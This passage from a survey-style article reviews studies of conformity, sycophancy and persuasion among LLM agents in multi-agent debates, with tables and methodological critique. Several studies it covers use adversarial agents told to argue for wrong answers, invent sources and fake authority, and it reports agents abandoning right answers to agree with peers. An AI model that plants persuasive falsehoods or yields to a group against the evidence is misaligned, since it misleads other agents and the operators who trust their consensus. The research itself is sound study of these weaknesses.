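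These shares probably overstate how much the reasons themselves influenced the agents' answers. Removing the last line of a message doesn't remove its conclusion. A passage explaining that Brazil's government sat in Rio until 1960 reveals the answer without a final line, so an agent that reads the "reasoning" version can still be influenced by the answer alone.

Hao and colleagues' table seems to show the opposite, with twice as many changes attributed to bare answers as to reasoning. Part of the difference comes from the sorting rule, which attributes a change to bare answers whenever they were enough to cause it, even if the reasoning would have caused it too. The overall rates avoid this problem and still show a larger effect from bare answers. GPT-4o changed 37.0 per cent of its answers when working alone, 46.9 per cent after seeing bare answers and 50.6 per cent after seeing the reasoning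 as well. GPT-4o may respond more to other agents' choices than Qwen does. Each agent also had four peers in Hao and colleagues' experiment, compared with two in Batra and colleagues' groups.

Even bad reasons can change an agent's answer. Hao and colleagues gave an agent a correct answer as its own previous answer, then showed it a wrong answer from a single peer, presented in one of four ways. The table shows how often three models adopted the wrong answer in the same 500 cases.

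| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With general remarks that solve nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of giving up right answers, so its high figures are not typical of ordinary debates. The comparison between messages is more useful than those figures. A wrong argument tailored to the question was the most effective message for all three models. General remarks worked on GPT-4o but made DeepSeek less likely to follow the peer. The tailored arguments were also longer than the other messages, which may explain some of their effect.

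### Whose words they are

The same text affects an agent differently depending on who the agent thinks wrote it. Batra and colleagues swapped an agent's own previous response with a peer's, so that the peer's words were labelled as the agent's own opinion. This multiplied the odds that the agent would give the answer in the relabelled text by about 2.1 on Qwen, 3.0 on Llama and 3.7 on Gemma. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. Since the words stayed the same, the quality of the argument can't explain the difference. An agent may therefore keep its first answer partly because the prompt labels that answer as its own.

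How the peer is described also affects the agent's answer. In another experiment, Batra and colleagues introduced the peer either as a tenured professor or as an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change of description multiplied the odds that the agent would give the peer's answer.

| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
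|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary person to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| From poor to strong track record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

A peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Preferring a good record to a title is reasonable, because a record is more direct evidence of accuracy. But the record here was only a phrase in the prompt, which the agent could not check.

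Batra and colleagues also traced the influence inside the models. A language model draws on earlier text mainly through an operation called attention, so they blocked attention to the peers' messages alone. This removed all of the peers' influence in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen it removed 80 per cent, because most of Qwen's layers carry earlier text forward in a different way that the block doesn't affect. These results are stronger evidence that the messages caused the shifts than a comparison of transcripts would be.

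### What the changes did to the group

The groups gained little accuracy from this influence. Batra and colleagues compared the majority answer after three rounds of debate with the majority among the first answers. They also compared debate with reflection on wrong unanimity, in which all agents end on the same false answer.

| Difference in percentage points | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
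| Accuracy, debate compared with first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity, debate compared with reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Llama's gain in accuracy is within the margin of error on the questions where a program could extract every agent's answer. Across all questions, debate appears to raise accuracy by about three points, but only because unreadable answers, which counted against the vote, were most common in the first round.

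Llama agents unanimously gave a wrong answer on 11.8 per cent of questions with reflection and 19.2 per cent with debate. An operator who took unanimity as a sign that an answer was correct would have accepted these wrong answers.

Debate produced these errors mainly by turning existing majorities into unanimous agreement. When a group began split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the group ended right or wrong. When the initial majority was wrong, groups of Qwen agents ended unanimous on its answer 76 per cent of the time after debate and 54 per cent after reflection. For Llama, the figures were 76 and 43 per cent.

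Batra and colleagues extended the debates to twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Of the groups that disagreed at first, 94 to 99 per cent were unanimous after debate, compared with about 36 per cent after reflection alone. On the disputed questions with a reference answer, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. By the formula for effective voters, the correlation between two agents' correctness was therefore at least 0.90 after debate and at most 0.38 after reflection.

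Any debate that ends in consensus would affect this measure similarly, even if all the agents reached the correct answer. The evidence of harm is the rise in unanimous wrong answers.

All three models are small, with 8 to 10 billion parameters according to Batra and colleagues, and the study used one protocol, in which each of three copies of a model read everything the other two wrote. Batra and colleagues don't claim that the effects would be the same size for larger models, other networks or mixed groups. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 610 of the questions, and the researchers report no independent human check of the reference answers to those questions.

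### Committees that kept their first answers

The committees in Qian's study, whose stated agreement depended heavily on tone, included more capable models, and their members rarely changed their answers. A member's last choice was the same as its first in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on the committee. The committees had two or three members and discussed 50 survey questions with no right answer. Some consisted only of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined it with its sister models Luna and Sol, and others combined it with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines.

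Members rarely changed their answers, and mostly did so when they conceded a point. When a member reported strong agreement with a peer's objection, it switched options every time in the two-member GPT committees and 55 per cent of the time in the mixed ones. Members that continued to disagree switched at most 3.1 per cent of the time. Each member wrote its reply, its level of agreement and its new choice in one go, so the stated agreement may describe the switch without having caused it.

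Qian also tried to provoke changes by secretly instructing one member of a mixed pair to oppose whatever the other had said. The other member expressed much more disagreement but switched options in only 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent without the instruction.

The arguments still had some effect on members that kept their choice. Qian asked the two open-weight models to rate their own earlier statements from 1 to 7 after reading either a peer's argument or neutral filler. In exchanges where the two sides disagreed, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.7 after filler and 5.8 after an argument, while Inkling's barely differed. Having already given an answer seemed to have a larger effect. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it went on to hold a probability of 45.9 per cent before its first turn and 93.0 per cent by its next turn, when its context included its own answer. Qian attributes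 the increase to having stated an answer, which fits Batra and colleagues' finding that agents give extra weight to text labelled as their own.

### How both findings can be true

Batra and colleagues found that peers strongly influence agents' answers, while Qian found that answers rarely change. These findings are compatible, partly because the percentages have different denominators. The 65.4 per cent for Qwen is a share of the answers that changed, so it is possible even if very few did. Qian's figures cover every question, including those on which the members agreed from the start and had little reason to change. Members strongly agreed with 64.7 to 92.4 per cent of the messages they answered, even without any instruction about tone. By contrast, Batra and colleagues' figures for effective voters come from questions on which the agents had first disagreed.

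A message can also have a strong influence without changing the answer. On Qwen, a full message from the peers multiplied the odds of the peer's answer by about 7. If an agent gives its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the peer's 40 per cent, the message lowers the probability of its own answer to about 18 per cent, and the agent will probably switch. If the agent starts at 99 per cent, the same message leaves it at about 93 per cent. Qian's open-weight members were close to this second case once they had stated a view.

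The type of question is a less convincing explanation. MAD Bench also includes matters of opinion, and debate increased agreement most on those questions. Compared with reflection, it raised the share of unanimous Qwen groups by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy. Small models can evidently converge on questions without a right answer, so the difference probably also depends on the models, their initial level of agreement, or how they exchanged messages, all of which differ between the two studies. Running Qian's committees on the disputed questions in MAD Bench, with a reflection baseline, would help to separate these explanations.

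## Do agents give in to a majority that is wrong?

In a real debate, an agent's peers may be right, wrong or divided, and their arguments vary from question to question. To test how an agent responds to a wrong majority, researchers therefore write the peers' answers themselves, much as Asch told his confederates which line to name. Only the agent being tested can change its answer.

### Six peers who agree

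Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a test of this kind called BenchForm. It contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Some have an answer that follows logically, while others concern language and context and leave more room for judgement. The agent faces each question under five protocols:

- Raw: the agent answers alone.
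- Correct Guidance: six peers give the right answer before the agent responds.
- Wrong Guidance: six peers all give the same wrong answer before the agent responds.
- Trust: the peers answer several earlier questions correctly, then all give the same wrong answer to the current one.
- Doubt: the peers answer the earlier questions wrongly, then all give the right answer to the current one.

Nobody tells the agent whether the earlier answers were right, so it has to judge its peers' record for itself.

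The conformity rate is the share of questions that the agent gets right alone but wrong under a protocol. If $R$ is the set of questions it gets right alone and $W_P$ the set it gets wrong under protocol $P$, then

$$CR_P = \frac{|R \cap W_P|}{|R|}$$

For Correct Guidance, the rate is instead the share of questions that the agent gets wrong alone but right with its peers' help. The independence rate is the share of the questions in $R$ that the agent still gets right under both Trust and Doubt.

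The eleven models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. The table gives conformity rates for the largest model of each family and for one small model.

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
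| Qwen2 7B | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |

Larger models were usually more independent. Within the Qwen2 family, the independence rate rose from 19.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model to 57.6 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter one.

"Conformity rate" is a misleading name under the Doubt protocol. The peers give the right answer, so an agent that errs has rejected the majority, probably because of the majority's record. The rate also counts every change to a wrong answer, including changes to answers no peer gave and changes that a second attempt alone would have produced. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports many responses on BIG-Bench Hard that were neither correct nor the peers' answer. But its comparison of unanimous and divided peers suggests much of the effect is real. Unanimous peers sharply lowered the accuracy of a small Llama 3 model, while peers who gave varied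 answers barely affected it, so the dialogue format alone can't explain the drop.

Weng and colleagues also varied the number of earlier questions. When it rose from one to five, Llama 3 70B's rate under Trust rose from 33.9 to 44.4 per cent. Splitting the peers had a larger effect. Under Doubt, the same model's rate fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent when three of the six peers instead answered the earlier questions correctly and the current one wrongly.

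A single dissenter didn't always reduce errors. Under Trust, Qwen2 72B erred in 39.9 per cent of cases when one of the six peers gave the right answer, compared with about 30 per cent when none did. But the dissenter had answered the earlier questions wrongly, so the agent had little reason to believe it.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked two of the models to explain 514 of these changes. Llama 3 70B acknowledged its peers' influence in 160 of 254 explanations, and Qwen2 72B in only 7 of 260. Both models had changed their answers under the same protocols, so they may differ in how they explain their decisions rather than in how they make them.

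### Models from 2026

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six much newer models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. In a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, for example, GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word was "relentless". The model then chose among four words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked a word it had used less often.

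The models were more likely to adopt the other participants' word if it was one they might have chosen themselves. When a model had sometimes written the word on its own, ten participants raised the share of its choices that went to that word by an average of 49 percentage points. When it had never written the word, the increase was 30 points for words close in meaning to its favourite, 24 for moderately close words and zero for distant ones. All six models followed the plausible words. For words they had written themselves, the average shift was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five participants had about as much influence as ten.

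These models therefore still follow a group, but only towards some answers. Several words fit most of the sentences, so an agent that switches to a near-synonym gives an answer that is hardly worse. The words far in meaning are most like Asch's wrong lines, and the models resisted the group on those. Filling in a blank is easy for a language model, so it is unclear whether the models would also resist on a hard reasoning question with a tempting wrong answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they didn't test this.

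### When following the majority is reasonable

An agent can reason well and still give up a right answer. Suppose three peers contradict it on a question with two possible answers, and all four agents are independently right 70 per cent of the time. The agent's own answer cancels out one of theirs, leaving odds of 49 to 9 that the peers are right, a probability of about 84 per cent, so the agent should switch. Even an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time should switch if six such peers contradict it, because their combined evidence of about 161 to 1 outweighs its own 99 to 1.

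This defence of following the majority holds only if the peers are independent and either about as able as the agent or numerous enough to make up for being less able. If all six peers copied a single answer, their agreement would support it with odds of only 7 to 3, and the 99 per cent agent should keep its own answer.

An experiment with scripted wrong peers can make a sensible policy of following the majority look foolish. Six independent peers who are each right 70 per cent of the time would all be wrong on fewer than one in a thousand questions, but under Wrong Guidance the peers are all wrong on every question. The experiment measures what the agent loses by following its peers, but not what it would normally gain. Real agents share errors much more often than independent peers would. In the debates by Wang and colleagues, about one in seven unanimous final answers was wrong.

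Following peers can also correct an agent's mistakes. Under Correct Guidance, where six peers gave the right answer, Qwen2 72B adopted it on 56.1 per cent of the questions it had got wrong alone, about twice the rate at which it abandoned right answers under Wrong Guidance. Llama 3.1 405B adopted right answers 29.0 per cent of the time and abandoned them 10.0 per cent of the time. Both models followed correct peers more readily than mistaken ones, perhaps because they were less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Qwen2 7B followed its peers nearly every time, whether they were right (98.7 per cent) or wrong (95.3 per cent).

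Reasonable deference should depend only on how likely the peers are to be right, so it can be tested. If an agent yields more often after a change that doesn't affect its peers' accuracy, deference to their evidence can't fully explain its behavior.

### Matching colours in company

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) made several such changes in a task close to Asch's. Their agents were twelve open models that can process images, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Each image showed a reference line, colour or box of dots, and the agent had to say which of two options matched it. The researchers kept only images that a model answered perfectly when alone, then added wrong answers from other participants.

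In most models, the probability of a wrong answer kept rising as the group grew to ten, and some models gave the wrong answer almost every time. In a few, the probability levelled off at three or four participants, as it did with Asch's students. Conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the participants gave the right answer and nearly disappeared when half did.

Conformity also rose as the two options became harder to tell apart. In Qwen2.5 32B, the correlation between difficulty and conformity on the colour task was 0.97. But a higher internal score for the right answer didn't consistently make a model less likely to conform. This is surprising if agents weigh their own evidence against that of others, although the score may be a poor measure of confidence.

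These results are consistent with reasonable deference. An even split is no evidence for either side, and people too should rely more on others when a question is hard. The agents' perfect scores don't show that deferring was unreasonable, since an agent can't know that the researchers selected only images it gets right.

Changes unrelated to accuracy also affect how much agents conform. Bellina and colleagues told some agents that the other participants would see their answer and told others that it would stay private. They used 100 pairs of sentences to reduce the influence of any particular wording, and most models conformed more when the answer was public. Agents also yielded more to participants who shared their assigned nationality or ethnicity, or even an arbitrary label such as "Group X", although sharing a label doesn't make a participant better at matching colours. The increase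 reached nearly 60 per cent in some cases.

Participants whom the prompt described as scientists, judges or policemen had more influence than participants with no description, while those described as children or chatbots had less. An agent may therefore yield less when its prompt identifies the other speakers as AI systems, as debate protocols often do.

### Ballots, reviews and shirt colours

Bito and colleagues, who had models choose between a banana and an apple, varied further details that had no bearing on the quality of the peers' judgement. GPT-5.1's conformity hardly changed when the ballot was named, but rose sharply when the prompt said that the vote would count in its performance review. In four of the six models, conformity also rose when the prompt said that the agent would keep working with the same people.

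Four models also followed a popular speaker more often than a stranger on the fruit question. The researchers made this speaker popular by adding a record of past meetings in which others had backed the speaker's choice of meeting time and wall colour. Three models were more likely to follow a new speaker who wore the same colour shirt as the popular one, one was less likely to, and two never conformed in this test.

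These results come from few prompts. Each condition had 120 repetitions, but four of the six models ran either at temperature 0, where repetitions are nearly identical, or at settings the researchers couldn't adjust. The repetitions are therefore little evidence of how well the results would hold for other wordings.

Bito and colleagues also compared how the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B changed when they added the sentence about a named ballot and when they added the one about informed peers. In the first 25 or so layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. This might reflect two kinds of conformity, but two sentences about different subjects would probably cause different changes anyway.

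Models can conform even when their prompts don't encourage it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents had a private belief opposed to what their group seemed to support. Some prompts also stated that others were supportive and gave the agent the goal of fitting in. Across eight models, removing the statement lowered conformity by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and removing the goal lowered it by about 14. Agents still conformed without either, when they had only a private belief and a conversation to read. Because agents didn't voice their opposition, they also underestimated how common it was. Their private estimates of the share opposed were 14 to 38 points below the actual 80 per cent.

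Deference to evidence can explain why agents yield more on hard questions and less to divided groups, but not why they yield more when they share a label with the group or answer in public.

### What remains after an agent gives in

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may have changed its mind, or may only be stating agreement. Its words are the same in both cases, so *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for a difference in the agent's activations.

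The researchers used questions that take two steps to answer. To complete "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model has to go from the church to Spain, then to Madrid. The middle step, Spain, is called the bridge. It doesn't appear in the prompt, so if a method finds "Spain" in the activations, the model must have produced it. The agent first answered alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the answer to a different question, such as Rome, whose bridge is Italy, and a moderator asked the agent to complete the sentence again.

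The researchers read the activations just before the agent began its second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations of a middle layer into a ranking of words by how strongly the model is disposed to say them. The score is the rate at which the agent's own bridge ranked in the top 100 of at least 128,000 vocabulary entries, minus the rate for an unrelated bridge. A score of 0 means that the agent's own bridge appeared there no more often than the unrelated one, and 1 is the maximum.

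Ni and Zou fixed the layers, question types and hypotheses for each model before collecting that model's test data. They used only questions where the model could get both steps right and had answered correctly alone. The scores in the table cover only the agents that gave in.

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in, earlier answer visible | 8% | 25% | 39% | 90% |
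| Bridge score, earlier answer visible | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Gave in, earlier answer hidden | 89% | 36% | 73% | 71% |
| Bridge score, earlier answer hidden | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that had just adopted the wrong answer still represented the bridge to the right one. The score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others when the cut-off was the top 10 words instead of the top 100.

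A model might work backwards to Spain from its own first answer, "Madrid", which is still in its context. The researchers therefore replaced the first answer with "(answer submitted)" and ran the second round again. The bridge now appeared in all four models, including Llama, so a model can compute it from the question alone while stating the majority's answer. It also appeared in agents that heard their peers before giving any answer.

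Hiding an agent's own first answer also changed how often it gave in. The change was largest in Qwen3.5-4B, where the rate rose from 8 to 89 per cent. The question, the peers and the model's knowledge were the same in both versions. An agent that weighed its own evidence against its peers' would have little reason to decide differently, because it could work out its first answer again. Batra and colleagues found that agents give extra weight to text labelled as their own, and here seeing its own answer seems to be nearly all that kept Qwen3.5-4B from following the group.

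The peers' reasoning also affected how often agents gave in. When the peers stated a wrong bridge before the wrong answer, as in "The country where the Sagrada Familia is located is Italy", 52 per cent of Gemma's agents and 97 per cent of Llama's gave in. When the peers stated the right bridge and erred only on the second step, 24 and 8 per cent did. Perhaps the mistake is easier to notice once the peers have named the right country. More peers didn't always have more influence, since Gemma's agents gave in to three peers in 25 per cent of cases and to five in only 8 per cent.

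### Why a represented premise is not a belief

A model can represent Spain without believing that the answer is Madrid. Someone persuaded that Rome is the capital of Spain would still think of Spain when asked about the Sagrada Familia. The activations are evidence about the first step of the reasoning, and an agent could have kept that step and changed its answer to the second. Agents that gave in also tended to represent the bridge behind their peers' answer, not just the one behind their original answer.

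Ni and Zou strengthened the original bridge in the agents' activations to test whether it could still affect the answer. In agents that had given in, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41 per cent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B. Strengthening an unrelated bridge did so in 8 and 9 per cent of cases. Strengthening the original bridge had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The researchers chose the best strength after seeing the results, and the difference for Qwen3.6-27B could be due to chance.

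A low score doesn't show that an agent was persuaded, either. In another control, a coordinator ordered agents to state the wrong answer whatever they believed. The agents were given no reason to change their minds, but the bridge score still fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models. An agent that already knows what to say may not work out the answer. Llama's score of 0.03 could therefore mean either that it was persuaded or that it only complied.

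Several parts of the project failed, including the researchers' first attempt to read the agent's preferred answer directly, as the letter of a multiple-choice option. They tested this method on 1,000 cases where they knew that the agent's own answer differed from the one it had to report. The method never ranked the agent's own letter first, so they abandoned it.

Reading the activations didn't improve group decisions either. In free debates among three copies of a model, a vote based on the internal rankings was 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate than a vote on the stated answers after the first exchange. Llama was the only model with enough agents that gave in to a real peer to measure their bridge score, which was 0.20 across 29 agents.

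The questions are also narrower than the Sagrada Familia example suggests. Each model knew both steps for only 3 to 9 per cent of the available facts. In three of the four models, no agent gave in on a question about a capital city, so most of the evidence comes from less familiar facts about people's birthplaces and universities.

### Sycophancy in open debate

Unlike scripted peers, the agents in an ordinary debate can all change their answers. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied sycophancy in such debates. Researchers normally use the term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, but they define it between agents as agreement that prioritizes harmony over the task.

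They counted how often a group that began divided, with at least one agent right, failed to agree unanimously on the right answer. With Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B on common-sense questions, this happened in 80 to 86 per cent of such debates between two agents and 43 to 52 per cent of those among three. These figures overstate how often agents gave in, because a debate also counts as a failure when two agents both keep their original answers.

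Yao and colleagues then asked another model, GPT-5-mini, to score how much each agent echoed others without independent reasoning. Agents with higher scores abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. But the researchers had told GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, which agents usually do when they abandon a right answer. Some of the correlation therefore comes from how the score was defined.

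Changing the agents' instructions gives more direct evidence. The researchers wrote eight prompts, from a "troublemaker" that should disagree when warranted to a "peacemaker" that should seek harmony even at the cost of accuracy. Pairs of Qwen agents answered 82.0 to 83.9 per cent of the common-sense questions correctly, and did worst when both were peacemakers. Across all the pairs and tests, the gap between the best and worst combinations was at most 5.9 points. Excessive agreeableness does some harm, but even without it in the prompt, pairs of Qwen agents did worse on the common-sense questions than a single Qwen agent, which scored 85.5 per cent.

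### Neutral agents between two sides

In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,600 debates in which agents argued for or against motions on basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and the gender pay gap. The debaters were stronger and weaker models from the same company, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5. After each of three turns, a neutral agent built on GPT-4o picked the most persuasive speaker.

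The table gives the share of turns in which GPT-4o picked a speaker from the side named first. The last column gives the share expected if it picked speakers at random.

| Sides | First side argues for the motion | First side argues against it | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong against one strong | 63.5% | 60.6% | 66.7% |
| One strong against one weak | 74.3% | 60.2% | 50.0% |
| One strong against two weak | 66.3% | 57.8% | 33.3% |
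| Two strong against one weak | 83.2% | 74.3% | 66.7% |

Choi, Kim and colleagues conclude that agents align with the majority. Yet when all the debaters were equally strong, the neutral agent picked the larger side slightly less often than a random choice would have. A side with two speakers has two chances to include the most persuasive one. The neutral agent also had no initial answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent abandons its view under pressure from a majority.

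The influence of stronger models is much clearer. One strong debater beat two weak ones in most turns, although a random choice would have favoured the pair two to one. GPT-4o may have recognised better arguments or preferred more fluent ones. The motions have no right answer, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

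## Do such channels carry persuasion rather than verifiable reasoning?

Arguments can mislead an agent even if it ignores majorities, labels and ballots. Three premises support the view that agents reasoning together in natural language mainly persuade one another:

1. The receiver gets text, not the evidence behind it.
2. What moves the receiver, such as fluency, length, confidence or claimed expertise, is as cheap to produce for a false conclusion as for a true one.
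3. The receiver doesn't work through the steps again for itself.

If all three hold, a consensus shows which agent was convincing, and that need not be the agent that was right.

By Bayes's rule, a convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion only if convincing arguments are more common for true conclusions than for false ones. If a sender can write a convincing case for 90 per cent of true conclusions and 30 per cent of false ones, such a case multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by 3. If it can do so for 90 per cent of both, the case leaves the odds unchanged, as a copied vote does. But a receiver that checks every step doesn't have to rely on how convincing the text is.

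### Claims to trust and claims to check

Suppose some agents are discussing whether 10,403 is prime. One writes, "I tested the possible divisors carefully and found none, so it is prime." Another writes, "101 × 103 = 10,403." The receiver has to trust the sender about the first message but can check the second by multiplying, regardless of the sender's ability or honesty. The check works even if the sender found the answer another way, so reasoning can be verifiable without being faithful to how the sender reached its conclusion.

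Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send and the receiver can't verify it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such talk can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver but wants a slightly different outcome. Suppose the receiver must estimate a quantity equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender knows the quantity and wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. If the receiver believed exact figures, the sender would inflate them, so they can't be credible.

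The sender can credibly convey at most whether the quantity is below or above 0.3. The receiver then estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A sender who knows that the quantity is 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so no sender gains by giving the wrong message. If the sender wants the estimate to be 0.25 or more too high, talk conveys nothing. If the sender wants an accurate estimate, it can state the quantity.

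Agents in a shared-answer debate are usually all told to find the right answer, which gives each a reason to report what it believes, so cheap talk between them could be informative. But that belief may be wrong, and an agent that has miscalculated writes as confidently as one that hasn't. Crawford and Sobel assume that the receiver knows how the sender's interests differ from its own and allows for the difference, so the receiver gets incomplete information but isn't misled on average. An agent that doesn't know how often its peers are wrong can't allow for their errors in the same way.

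In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed the case in which the sender can stay silent but can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost. If buyers assumed that unproven goods were average, every seller with better goods would show proof. The goods still unproven would be worse on average, so sellers with the better ones among them would show proof too, and so on until only the worst goods remained unproven. Buyers should therefore take silence as a sign of poor quality, provided they know that sellers have proof to show.

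A message carries verifiable reasoning if it gives the receiver something to check without trusting the sender, such as a multiplication, an input that makes a program fail, or a passage in a document that the receiver can open. Like a sceptical buyer, the receiver can also give no credit to a claim that the sender could easily have backed up but didn't. But the receiver still has to do the checking, because an invented quotation works just as well as a real one if nobody opens the document.

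### How cheaply a false case can convince

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested what makes a false message convincing. One representative agent read the answers and justifications of five peers, then decided alone. The researchers told some peers to argue for a particular wrong option and allowed them to invent sources and fake authority. The other peers simply answered the question.

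The table gives the representative's accuracy on 200 economics and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro. All six agents used the same model.

| Adversaries among the five peers | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 66.5% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 66.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 65.5% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 51.0% | 36.0% |
| 4 | 54.5% | 35.5% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 41.5% | 16.5% | 0.5% |

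One or two adversaries reduced accuracy only slightly, but it fell quickly once adversaries were in the majority. These results don't separate persuasion from conformity, because each extra adversary adds a vote as well as an argument, and replaces a peer that might have given the right answer.

Ko and colleagues also varied the adversaries' ability. With three adversaries, a representative built on Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro when the adversaries used the same model and 22.6 per cent when they used the larger Qwen2.5-14B. A representative built on the 14B model scored 37.4 per cent against weaker adversaries, instead of 31.3. The prompt identified the peers only by number, so the difference must come from what they wrote, and more capable models apparently write better arguments for false answers.

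Longer arguments had a less consistent effect. The researchers had a single adversary write arguments ranging from one sentence to three paragraphs. They used BBQ, a test of social bias that asks questions about short stories to see whether the answers follow stereotypes. On stories about gender that contained the answer, the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-14B representative fell from 81.4 per cent with one sentence to 71.9 with three paragraphs. When the story didn't contain the answer and the right response was "unknown", accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, the longer argument lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.7 points, depending on the model and subject. Three paragraphs can also contain more false claims than one sentence, so length itself may not be the cause.

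The researchers then told three adversaries to stress their expertise, argue logically or appeal to emotion. None of these styles made the adversaries more effective against Qwen2.5-7B. Against Qwen2.5-14B, claims of expertise and logical arguments lowered accuracy further on MMLU-Pro. On BBQ, all three styles lowered accuracy by up to 7 points when the story lacked the answer and had no effect when it contained the answer.

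Ko and colleagues' results show that a one-line instruction is enough to produce a convincing case for a falsehood. But only the adversaries had instructions to be persuasive, so the results don't rule out an advantage for truth. Right answers might have held up better if their supporters had tried equally hard to persuade.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closer to an equal contest. The researchers gave some AI judges a true background belief about a debate's topic and others a false one. Panels of these judges read the debate, chose between a true and a false statement, and then discussed their choices. The table shows how often judges in the minority abandoned their answers during the discussion.

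| Panel | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Truth was at a disadvantage among copies of one model and at an advantage in mixed panels, but the difference was statistically clear only with seven judges. The researchers planted the beliefs through the prompt, so the figures may partly reflect how closely each model follows such instructions.

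### One persuasive agent among three

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of open debate, put one adversary in a group of three for three rounds. The researchers gave the adversary a wrong answer and reminded it each round not to change its answer. The tests covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. In groups built on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, the majority's accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points between the first and last rounds. In groups built on GPT-4o, the change ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, and the other agents agreed with the adversary less often at the end than at the start.

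One debate concerned why C programs are prone to buffer overflow, in which data spill over the memory reserved for them. An agent first answered correctly, giving the decisive fact that many standard functions don't check whether the data will fit. After reading the adversary's case for "no storage check in the external memory", it switched to that answer, which it called "more encompassing".

More rounds didn't correct these mistakes, because agents that had adopted the wrong answer didn't switch back. Warning that an adversary might be present helped only some models.

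Amayuelas and colleagues made the adversary's text more persuasive while its answer remained false. They had it write several arguments and used another model to pick the most convincing one. On the questions about misconceptions, this turned the GPT-4o group's gain of 2.6 points into a loss of 5.0 and increased the GPT-3.5 group's loss from 25.6 to 32.4.

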